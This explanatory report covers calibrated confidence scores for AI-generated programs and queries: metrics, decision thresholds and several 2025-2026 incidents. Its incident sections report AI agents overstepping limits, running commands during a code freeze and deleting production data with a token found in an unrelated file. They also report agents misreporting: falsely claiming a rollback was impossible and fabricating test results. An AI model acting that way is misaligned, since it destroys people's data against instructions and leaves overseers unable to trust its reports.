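# Calibrated confidence before generated code and queries are executed

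## Generated programs, actions and what calibrated confidence means

Many AI systems carry out a request by writing and running a program. The program may be a database query, a call to a calendar service, a shell command or a few hundred lines of Python, and the person who made the request often never sees it. Unlike a wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer, a mistake in one of these programs can delete a record or cancel an appointment.

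Such a system can attach to each program a *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the program is correct. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often programs are correct, so that about 80% of the programs given 0.8 are correct. *Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) argues that calibration is central to safety here because the system can use confidence to decide whether to run a program, check it with a person or withhold it. Most of the argument is close to common sense, but one part is a claim about how particular models behave, which only measurement can establish.

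### From a sentence to a changed calendar

Take a user who tells a digital assistant, "cancel my meetings with Dana next week". Meron (2022), in *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design*, gives the program for a very similar request, "Cancel my 10 AM tomorrow":

```
DeleteEvent(AND(starts_at(Tomorrow()), starts_at(NumberAM(10))))
```

In the same notation the Dana request would come out roughly as:

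```
DeleteEvent(AND(with_attendee("Dana"), starts_at(NextWeek())))
```

The software that runs the program searches the calendar for events that match the description inside `AND`, and `DeleteEvent` then removes them. Meron's notation is a shorter form of the one used in SMCalFlow, a dataset of about 41,500 dialogues in which annotators paired each user's request with a program. In the original notation, deletion takes one step to find the event and ask the user to confirm, and another to delete it through an outside service. *Simplifying Semantic Annotations of SMCalFlow* (2022) calls such changes *side effects*, a term from programming.

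With Google Calendar the deletion itself comes down to one line of Python, here taken from Google's *Events* reference page for programmers:

```
service.events().delete(calendarId='primary', eventId='eventId').execute()
```

By this point, the program contains no reference to Dana. The call includes the event's identifier but not the assistant's reason for choosing it, so Google's servers would delete the wrong event just as they would the right one. A successful call returns an empty response either way. An optional setting notifies all the guests.

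A calendar event deleted by mistake can be hard or impossible to restore. According to Google's *Delete an event*, a help page for users, deleting an event also removes it from the calendars of everyone invited. The user can restore it from the trash for 30 days, but the guests then have to reply to the invitation again, and somebody else may have taken the room. If the deletion covered "this and following" instances of a repeating meeting, they don't go to the trash and can't be restored. According to Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent*, the documentation of a calendar tool, the deletion reaches Google immediately, attendees are notified, and it "cannot be undone", so the assistant should confirm first. By default, the tool deletes the whole series of a repeating meeting. A program could therefore identify the right Dana and the right week but still permanently delete a weekly meeting because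 it left that setting unchanged.

Andreas, Bufe and colleagues (2020) sorted 100 of their model's errors by hand in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, the paper that introduced SMCalFlow. In 21 of them the model left out part of the request, such as a search condition, and in another 21 it got names or other entities wrong. If the model leaves `starts_at(NextWeek())` out of the Dana program, the program is still valid but matches every meeting with Dana. Their software raises an error when a user asks about 30 February, but it would not raise one for this omission.

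The time to stop the program is after the model has produced it and before the deletion runs. Andreas and colleagues separate building a program from evaluating it, and in one of their sample dialogues the assistant shows a draft calendar entry and asks "Does this look right?" before committing anything. The assistant would use a confidence score at the same point. It would go ahead with the deletion at high confidence, list the meetings it has found and ask the user at middling confidence, and leave the calendar alone at low confidence. The search could run in every case because it doesn't change the calendar.

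Stengel-Eskin (2024), in the workshop slides *Confidence-based Rephrasing, Refinement, and Selection*, marks confidence as available without execution and accuracy as available only with it. The assistant needs a probability only because it cannot check directly that it has the right meetings.

### Parsers, queries, code and agents

The Dana request is an example of *semantic parsing*, the translation of a plain-language request into a program a machine can run. The target language is often small and designed for the task, with functions for events, people, places and dates.

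*Text-to-SQL* is the same task with SQL, the standard language for querying databases, as the target. *Calibrated Interpretation* gives the example of translating "What are the numbers of all flights coming from Los Angeles?" into `SELECT flno FROM flight WHERE origin = "Los Angeles"`. The correct query depends on how the database names its tables and columns, so the model needs those names along with the question.

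In *code generation*, a model writes code in a general-purpose language such as Python, from a single function to a change across a large project. Such a language allows far more possible programs, and far more kinds of error, than a calendar language does.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over several steps and gets the result of each step before choosing the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying code, managing databases and running complex workflows as typical work for agents. An agent handling the Dana request might search the calendar, read the results, look Dana up in a directory and then issue several deletions, with a chance of error at each step.

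### What "correct" refers to

The probability that a program is correct means little without a definition of "correct". For the user, a program is correct if it does what they meant. Researchers rarely know what the user meant, so they use substitute criteria, and the measured calibration depends on which one they choose.

*Exact match* counts a program as correct only if it is identical to a reference program that an annotator wrote. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme point out that `x > 0 AND x < 5` fails against the reference `x < 5 AND x > 0`, though the two are logically the same. Andreas and colleagues examined 100 errors and considered 15 of them acceptable programs. Exact match therefore makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

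*Execution accuracy* compares the results of running the generated and reference programs. It errs in the other direction, by accepting some wrong programs. If the reference query returns nothing, any query that returns nothing passes, whatever the user asked. Running both queries on a suite of test databases removes many of these false passes. Execution accuracy couldn't be measured for the SMCalFlow calendar programs because the dataset came without the software needed to run them.

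Correctness can also leave out properties the user cares about, such as security. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) observes that most earlier work tested confidence against whether code functions, not whether it is secure. A confidence score can be well calibrated for one of these properties and badly calibrated for the other.

### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

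Write $c_i$ for the confidence in program $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not. Perfect calibration is the condition

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

*Overconfidence* is confidence higher than the share of programs that turn out correct, and *underconfidence* is the reverse. An overconfident assistant deletes meetings it should have asked about, while an underconfident one pesters the user over requests it had understood. In practice no system meets the condition exactly, as Guo and colleagues noted in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and a finite set of results gives only an estimate of the gap. Their main measure, which they credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015), sorts outputs into bins of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. This is the *expected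 calibration error*, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ the share of those that are correct and $\bar{c}_b$ their average confidence. The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

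*Discrimination* is a different property: how well the score ranks correct programs above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect programs, and with ties counting half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

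Suppose an assistant produces 100 programs. It states a confidence of 0.95 for 50 of them, of which 40 are correct, and 0.60 for the other 50, of which 30 are correct.

The programs with a confidence of 0.95 have an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.15. The programs with a confidence of 0.60 have an accuracy of 0.60, so there is no gap. Each group contains half the programs, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

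For the Brier score, each correct program at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each incorrect one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for a group total of 9.125. At 0.60, each correct program adds 0.16 and each incorrect one adds 0.36, for a group total of 12. Dividing the combined total of 21.125 by 100 programs gives a score of about 0.211.

For AUROC, 70 correct and 30 incorrect programs form 2,100 pairs. The correct program has the higher score in 800 pairs (40 correct at 0.95 against 20 incorrect at 0.60) and the lower score in 300. The remaining 1,000 pairs are ties and count as half each, so the AUROC is 1,300 out of 2,100, or about 0.62. The rule for ties matters a good deal when a model states only a few different confidence scores. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit and would put the same assistant at 0.38, apparently worse than guessing.

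The three measures come apart when the scores change and the programs stay as they are:

| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.60 (the original) | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 for every program | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.62 |

Lowering 0.95 to 0.80 corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, though it may change the Brier score. Reporting ECE alone would be misleading for the row with 0.70 throughout, because its calibration is perfect but its score is useless for deciding which programs to run. Its Brier score is also slightly better than the original's, even though the original scores carry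 some information about which programs are right.

Researchers therefore choose a measure to suit the purpose. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence that models report in words is often on the wrong scale. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the Brier score as a summary measure because it responds to both calibration and discrimination. They report one minus the score, so higher is better in their results. ECE also depends on where the bins fall. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme call it brittle, and they adapt the bins to the data and inspect plots alongside the score.

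Two more quantities describe the results when a system uses its scores to decide which programs to run. *Coverage* is the share of requests for which it runs a program, and *selective risk* is the share of those executed programs that are wrong. If the system runs all 100 programs, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. If it runs only the 50 programs scored 0.95, coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 20%. Ten of those 50 programs are wrong, whereas a calibrated score of 0.95 would mean only two or three errors.

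Giving up coverage for lower risk is an older idea than language models that write programs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let a user set a tolerable error rate and had an image classifier reject pictures until it met that rate. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a 2% error rate, with 99.9% probability, while answering for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as an error if the right label was missing from the classifier's five best guesses. For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports similar measures under the name "selective execution", including the success rate when the agent attempts only the half of its tasks with the highest early confidence.

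### The safety argument of 2023

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme make their case in a single paragraph of the introduction to *Calibrated Interpretation*. Taken apart, it runs as follows:

1. Systems execute the programs that semantic parsers produce, and so act on the world.
2. Some of those actions have irreversible effects, above all in physical settings such as robotics.
3. A system should therefore hold back or ask for clarification when it is likely to be wrong. When it is likely to be right it should go ahead, because needless questions annoy people and can make the system unusable.
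4. Confidence can guide this choice only if it tracks the probability of success.

A product's design determines whether it executes its programs and whether a person looks at them first, and anyone with access can look this up. Whether an action can be reversed depends on the tools, not the model, and takes some care to establish, as the trash folder and the repeating meeting show. It also varies by request within one product. "Do I have anything going on tonight?" only reads the calendar, so the argument has much less force there.

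The claim about holding back is conceptual. It rests on the idea that a likely mistake with lasting consequences is worth a question, and no experiment on a model bears on it. The burden a question places on the user could be measured, and the result would affect when asking is worthwhile. *Did You Mean...?* (2023), a companion paper by the same two researchers, presents a system that asks users to confirm doubtful programs. It defines safety as rejecting unsuccessful programs before executing them. That definition makes safety easy to measure, but it gives the same weight to mistakenly cancelling a lunch and mistakenly deleting a series of board meetings.

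A confidence score unrelated to success cannot guide anyone, which is clear without testing. Whether a particular model's score tracks success has to be measured for each new model and each new kind of request. In the 2023 tests, most models were fairly well calibrated on dialogue requests but overconfident on database queries.

*Calibrated Interpretation* says confidence should be "well-correlated" with the probability of success. This is a weaker requirement than calibration, although *Did You Mean...?* treats the two as the same. The scores of 0.99 and 0.98 in the table are exactly as correlated with success as the original scores are. A designer who had studied past results could set a threshold between them and run the same 50 programs, but couldn't tell from the score of 0.98 alone that two in five of those programs will be wrong. The argument as worded therefore supports a need for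 discrimination, and a further argument about what the decision requires is needed to show that the probabilities must be calibrated.

It also assumes that low confidence will stop the program. That is a safe assumption for a parser, where ordinary code compares the score with a threshold, but less safe for an agent that decides for itself whether to continue. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered 64 command-line tasks so that an agent should stop and report a problem. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped in the required way, for the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 26 of them.

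## What happens when a wrong program is executed

A wrong program can stop with an error, return a wrong result that looks right, or change or destroy something. Which of these happens depends partly on luck. If the assistant handling the Dana request sends the wrong event identifier, Google returns an error if no event has that identifier and deletes the wrong meeting if one does.

### Errors, wrong answers and damage

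An error is usually the least harmful outcome because everyone can see it. If the flight query from the previous section refers to a column that the table doesn't have, the database rejects the query and the user loses a few seconds. Errors do more harm when a program stops partway through a series of changes. An assistant that crashes after deleting three of five meetings leaves the calendar in a state the user didn't ask for.

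A visible error can also lead to damage when an agent is running the code, because the agent chooses its next step in response to the error. Two of the incidents below began with a harmless error, and the agent caused the damage while trying to fix it.

Suppose the flight query filters on the destination instead of the origin. The database returns a list of real flight numbers, and nothing in the list shows that they are the wrong ones. Researchers can count such errors in tests, but in real use a silent error gets reported only if somebody notices it. Destroyed data is therefore heavily overrepresented in published incidents.

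The damage can also go unnoticed. A program that sets the wrong price on 200 products in a database finishes without an error, and the new prices look normal.

### What sets the size of the harm

An action that is easy to undo does little lasting harm, however wrong it was, but the chance to undo it often expires. In Google Calendar, someone can restore a mistakenly deleted event from the trash with a few clicks, but only for 30 days. The time until detection also matters for wrong answers. There may be nothing to undo on the first day, but a month later budgets and contracts may depend on the wrong figure.

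The damage a wrong program does depends on how fast it acts compared with how quickly a person can stop it, and its permissions set the upper limit. A script that deletes 500 files a second will delete 5,000 if somebody stops it after ten seconds, but only 200 if it has access to only 200. Speed and permissions are usually fixed before the model writes anything, so the person who connects an agent to a live database has usually already determined how much a wrong program can destroy.

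### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing on the live system is supposed to change.

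The agent ran commands on the live database anyway. Fortune (2025), relying on Lemkin's posts, reported that this deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not roll the database back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide describes a rollback that covers database changes. Jack Vanlightly, in an essay on repairing the damage agents do, writes that Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's advice and got his data back, but a news report reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had fabricated test results and data, which is the closest any incident here comes to a plausible wrong result.

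None of these accounts includes the exact command or explains its purpose, so it is hard to tell what, if anything, the agent had wrong about the database. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware, but that is a poor guide to what happened inside a language model. The accounts do establish that it broke an instruction. A score for whether the commands would run as written would have been useless, because the freeze prohibited them even at a confidence of 1. But the claim about the rollback was a factual statement that somebody could check, and a low score on it would have given Lemkin a reason to read the guide before he believed his data was gone.

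### PocketOS and the staging volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

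The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied only the model.

The agent was doing a routine job in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a mismatch between login credentials. Up to that point this was an ordinary visible error. To fix it, the agent set out to delete a *volume*, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway this instruction:

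```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Like the calendar call in the previous section, the instruction consists of an action and an identifier, with no mention of staging or production. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, and the whole process took nine seconds. The same deletion through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours.

A token made for managing domains could delete a production database, and the two companies disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that were available and says this token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, because the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

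Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane found that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they had been deleted with it, and he restored a copy that was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also held separate disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website. Railway recovered the data about two days later, by Mallett's account. That was too late for Saturday morning, when people came to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Nobody at PocketOS knew that morning that the data could be recovered, and Crane spent the day helping the companies piece together bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

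Deleting the volume could have been harmless only if staging alone used it. When asked afterwards to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed this and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A calibrated confidence score for that guess might well have stopped the deletion, or at least led the agent to check. Looking up which environments use a volume does not modify anything, so the agent could have done it at any level of confidence.

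The agent had also broken its instructions, which included a rule against guessing and a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. It is hard to read these rules as permission to delete a database volume that nobody had mentioned. On a very literal reading, the second rule might not apply to a request to Railway, because the rule, as the agent quoted it, covers commands in Git, a program that records the history of a project's files.

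### A live database used as a scratch copy

The third case is smaller and relies on one developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retold for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. In July 2026, the developer of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent was allowed to explore the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content.

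Among other things it used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure from code. Prisma keeps a list of *migrations*, the recorded steps that build the structure from nothing. To work out what those steps produce, it can replay them in a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent ran a command of this form:

```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url [the live database]
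```

Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated list of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with the site's users, reviews and ratings. Two tables were lost entirely because the old migrations did not include them. Within minutes, the agent noticed the problem, wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then reported that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault.

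According to SecurityLab's headline, the model confused the working environment with a test one. The published details fit that explanation, but they also fit another, that the agent knew which database it was using and misunderstood the option. Programmers usually use "diff" to mean a comparison, which sounds like an operation that only reads data.

Because of this difference, a confidence score for "this address belongs to a scratch database" would have covered only the first mistake. A score for "this command leaves the live data unchanged" would have covered both, and it is closer to what the developer cared about.

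This time the developer had deliberately granted full access, so nobody had to search for a password. Backups and other copies of the content preserved most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

### Links that looked like folders

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a mirror copy of a project on a Windows computer. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. Like the other accounts, it relies on a Reddit post that, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer has since deleted. No one has independently confirmed the reported file losses.

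The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, but this failure was again visible and harmless. The agent then wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

The script's log shows 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, which the script was supposed to delete, and the other 48,218 were live files, by the developer's count. The script ran for 103 seconds and had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

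The agent also deleted files in the folder where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable. Of the four agents' deletions described here, this one was fast and the hardest to undo, even though the agent needed only ordinary access to the developer's own files.

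The script was safe only if everything beneath the old copy's folder belonged to the old copy. The model quite possibly never represented this as a question, which makes it harder to imagine a low score on that specific condition, but calibration doesn't strictly require one. A system could learn from past results that deletion scripts written on the spot for Windows go wrong more often than their tidy appearance suggests, and lower its confidence in all of them, even without information about junctions. A trial run that only listed the files would have shown the problem more directly, since the list would have been more than seven times as long as the old copy's contents.

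### A television series and other reports

In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, noted that the story came from unnamed sources, and Euronews (2026), in *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*, reported that the claims about AI had been disputed from the start.

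The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the series again, but it will not air until 2027. TV4 and the production company both have an interest in how the story is told. Still, a named executive and an internal investigation are stronger evidence than anonymous sources, so the case doesn't belong on a list of AI incidents.

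Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error. Again, the agent was wrong about its target, and its attempted repair did more damage than the original error.

A second case looks more like an ordinary bug. Two variables in the agent's program collided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a third case, in which an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

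### What a calibrated score could have stopped

The four main cases differ in what went wrong, and a confidence score is relevant to only part of what went wrong. News reports tend to treat all of these incidents as one kind of event, an agent "going rogue".

| Case | The action was safe only if | Instruction broken | Access the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unknown | The freeze on all changes | The live database, on the platform where the agent ran |
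| PocketOS, April 2026 | The volume served staging alone | Rules against guessing and unrequested destruction | A token made for web domains, with account-wide powers |
| Scratch copy, July 2026 | The database was disposable, or the option only read it | None reported | Full access, which the developer had granted |
| Junctions, September 2026 | The old copy's folders held only its own files | None reported | The developer's own files |

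Calibration could help with what the second column describes. In the last three cases, the command was well formed and did what its documentation or code would lead an expert to expect, so a high score for "does this program work?" could have been accurate. The error was about the program's surroundings: which environment used a volume, what a tool does to a database, or where a folder leads. A useful score would have had to measure how likely the program was to do what the person wanted in those surroundings.

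Even then, a calibrated score could have stopped these actions, but it might not have. Of 1,000 deletions at a calibrated confidence of 0.99, about ten will be wrong, and the score doesn't indicate which ten. Whether 0.99 is high enough depends on how much harm a wrong deletion does, which the next section covers.

Broken instructions are a different problem. A forbidden action is by definition not what the user meant, so a calibrated score for it should be close to zero, and separate software that compared the score with a threshold would have blocked the Replit commands. But a plain rule that refused all changes during a freeze would also have blocked them, without estimating anything. If the score were only more text for the agent to consider, an agent that had disregarded the freeze could disregard the score too.

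Permissions affect what kind of failure follows when a program is wrong, though they have no direct effect on whether it is wrong. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, the agent could have made the same guess and sent the same instruction, but Railway would have returned an error and the customers would have collected their cars.

The published accounts report no confidence scores for any of these cases. The cases show the damage an error can do, but they can't prove that a model was miscalibrated. The agent at PocketOS may have been overconfident about the volume. It is just as possible that a score taken before the deletion would have been low, and that the deletion went ahead because no part of the system required one.

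The agents' apologies don't settle this, since a model writes them after seeing the outcome and in reply to an angry user. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models, in cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the internet, had tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. It added that it should not have relied only on what a model said to make strong claims about what the model believed.

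Incident reports also leave out the successes. Agents presumably delete old copies and unused volumes every day without trouble, and nobody writes about it. Measuring calibration would require counting those successes too, and recording a confidence score for every program before it runs.

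## Why the decision to execute needs an accurate probability

The confidence needed to run generated code depends on how much a correct run would help and how much harm a wrong one would do. A confidence of 0.99 is enough to delete a lunch from a calendar, but probably not to delete a company's database. The rule for setting this threshold dates from 1957, when it was used for programs that read printed numbers.

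### The execution threshold

Count a correct run as a gain of 1, a wrong run as a loss of $L$, and withholding the program as 0. $L$ is then the number of correct runs it takes to make up for one wrong run. If a program is correct with probability $p$, running it is worth on average

$$p - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L.$$

This is at least as good as withholding when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The right-hand side is the *execution threshold*. In betting terms, the odds that the program is correct must be at least $L$ to 1.

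| Loss from a wrong run, L | Execution threshold | Wrong runs per 100 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The engineer C. K. Chow derived the rule for a machine that read characters printed in magnetic ink on business documents. His 1957 and 1970 papers both appear in a collection edited by Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The machine could read a character correctly, misread it or reject it, and Chow assigned these outcomes losses of $w_c$, $w_m$ and $w_r$ respectively. The machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is correct is below $(w_m - w_r)/(w_m - w_c)$. With $w_m = L$, $w_r = 0$ and $w_c = -1$ (a gain is a negative loss), this threshold is $L/(1+L)$.

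The 1970 paper adds a guarantee that, at $L = 9$, no more than 10% of the accepted characters will be wrong. The error rate is usually lower because most accepted characters lie above the threshold. For generated programs, this is an upper bound on selective risk. The machine also rejects some characters that it would have read correctly. Both papers assume that the machine has the true probabilities. Chow could support this assumption with known statistics of ink and noise, but no such statistics support a language model's confidence.

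### When a wrong probability changes the action

Suppose $L = 9$, so the threshold for execution is 0.9, and a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each program in a group of which only 70% are correct. The system runs them all because 0.95 is above the threshold. At the stated probability, each run has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, but at the true rate the expected value is 0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2.0. Over 100 runs, the system loses 200 on average instead of gaining 50.

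A model can also be underconfident. If it assigns a probability of 0.80 to 100 programs that are correct 95% of the time, the system withholds them all because 0.80 is below the threshold. Nothing breaks and perhaps nobody notices, but running each program would have been worth 0.5, so users lose 50 in total.

With $L = 1$, the first model's overconfidence changes no decision, because the threshold is 0.5 and both 0.95 and 0.70 are above it. The average payoff per run is 0.4 instead of the predicted 0.9, but running the programs is still better than withholding them. The overconfidence changes no decision at $L = 99$ either, because the system would withhold the programs at both 0.95 and 0.70. It leads to the wrong decision only when $L$ is between about 2.3 and 19.

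Miscalibration therefore changes the action only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the exact loss. In the units used here it is

$$(1+L)\,\Bigl|\,p_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{L}{1+L}\,\Bigr|$$

for each decision that changes, and zero for the rest. This gives 10 × 0.20 = 2.0 for the overconfident model and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the underconfident one. The stated number isn't in the formula. A model that states 0.91 for programs that are right 70% of the time does as much harm as one that states 0.99. A model that states 0.85 for programs that are right 30% of the time is much worse calibrated than either, and at $L = 9$ it costs nothing. A small calibration error on a benchmark can thus be expensive in use, and a large one can be free.

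The loss from underconfidence is at most 1 per program, the value of a correct run that didn't happen, but the loss from overconfidence can be as high as $L$. Overconfidence is therefore the main safety concern for dangerous actions, while underconfidence mostly makes a system less useful.

Over many programs, the loss from inaccurate confidence is more gradual, because a larger bias puts more programs on the wrong side of the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies a system that either acts or hands the decision to a person. It proves that if the system's confidence is off by a constant amount, the expected loss rises with the size of the error.

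A case close to the $L = 9$ example has occurred in practice. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, trained a separate model to score the answers that an agent, GPT-4o-mini, had extracted from a database of intensive-care records. The model's uncorrected scores were between 0.9 and 1.0 for 44% of the answers, but only 71% of those answers were right. At $L = 9$, delivering them would have lost about 1.9 per answer.

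### A good ranking and a tuned threshold

The argument so far does not show that the score has to be a probability. A designer can use past results to find the score above which running programs is worthwhile and set the cut-off there, even with scores like the 0.99 and 0.98 in the first section.

For a single fixed penalty, the objection is correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.8 threshold. If the probability is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that tuning the threshold removes all the loss caused by miscalibration, as long as accuracy never falls as the score rises. Tuning may even be the sounder practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when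 the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that finding the right cut-off for raw scores takes the same information as *recalibration*, which uses past outputs of known correctness to turn those scores into probabilities. The cut-off is also right for only one level of harm from an error.

Half of the 100 programs from the first section came from a group that was right 80% of the time, and half from a group that was right 60% of the time. The table gives the total gain or loss on these programs for different values of $L$ when a system compares each set of scores directly with $L/(1+L)$.

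| Confidence stated for the two groups | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | +40 | +10 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | +40 | +10 | −50 |
| 0.70 for every program | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | +40 | −20 | −200 |

A designer could improve the last row's result at $L = 3$ by moving the cut-off to 0.985, so that only the better group runs. At $L = 9$ the same cut-off would still result in a loss of 50, and at $L = 1$ it would withhold 50 programs that were worth 10 in total. Each value of $L$ needs its own cut-off, and a designer who finds them all has in effect recalibrated the scores by working out how often programs with each score are correct.

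The harm from a wrong action varies within a single product. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent should go ahead if it is sending printed documents, but check the address first if it is sending something valuable. If the only choices are to run the action or withhold it, a confidence of 0.72 is enough to run it only when $L$ is below about 2.6. The address and the confidence are the same in both cases, so no cut-off on confidence alone can separate them.

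A tuned threshold can also go out of date when the model changes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, simulated a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it must not touch. A language model estimated the chance of an accident, and the system carried out the push if the estimate was below a threshold. The researchers then trained the model further on comparisons of which of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened, which inflated its estimates of danger. With the old threshold, the system refused safe pushes. On a scale where a successful push is worth 1, it did about 0.03 worse per decision than a model that had learned from the same comparisons without the distortion. A new threshold recovered the loss, but finding it required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons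 were supposed to make unnecessary. The effect was small, averaging below 0.01 when the researchers removed physically impossible outcomes from the model's options.

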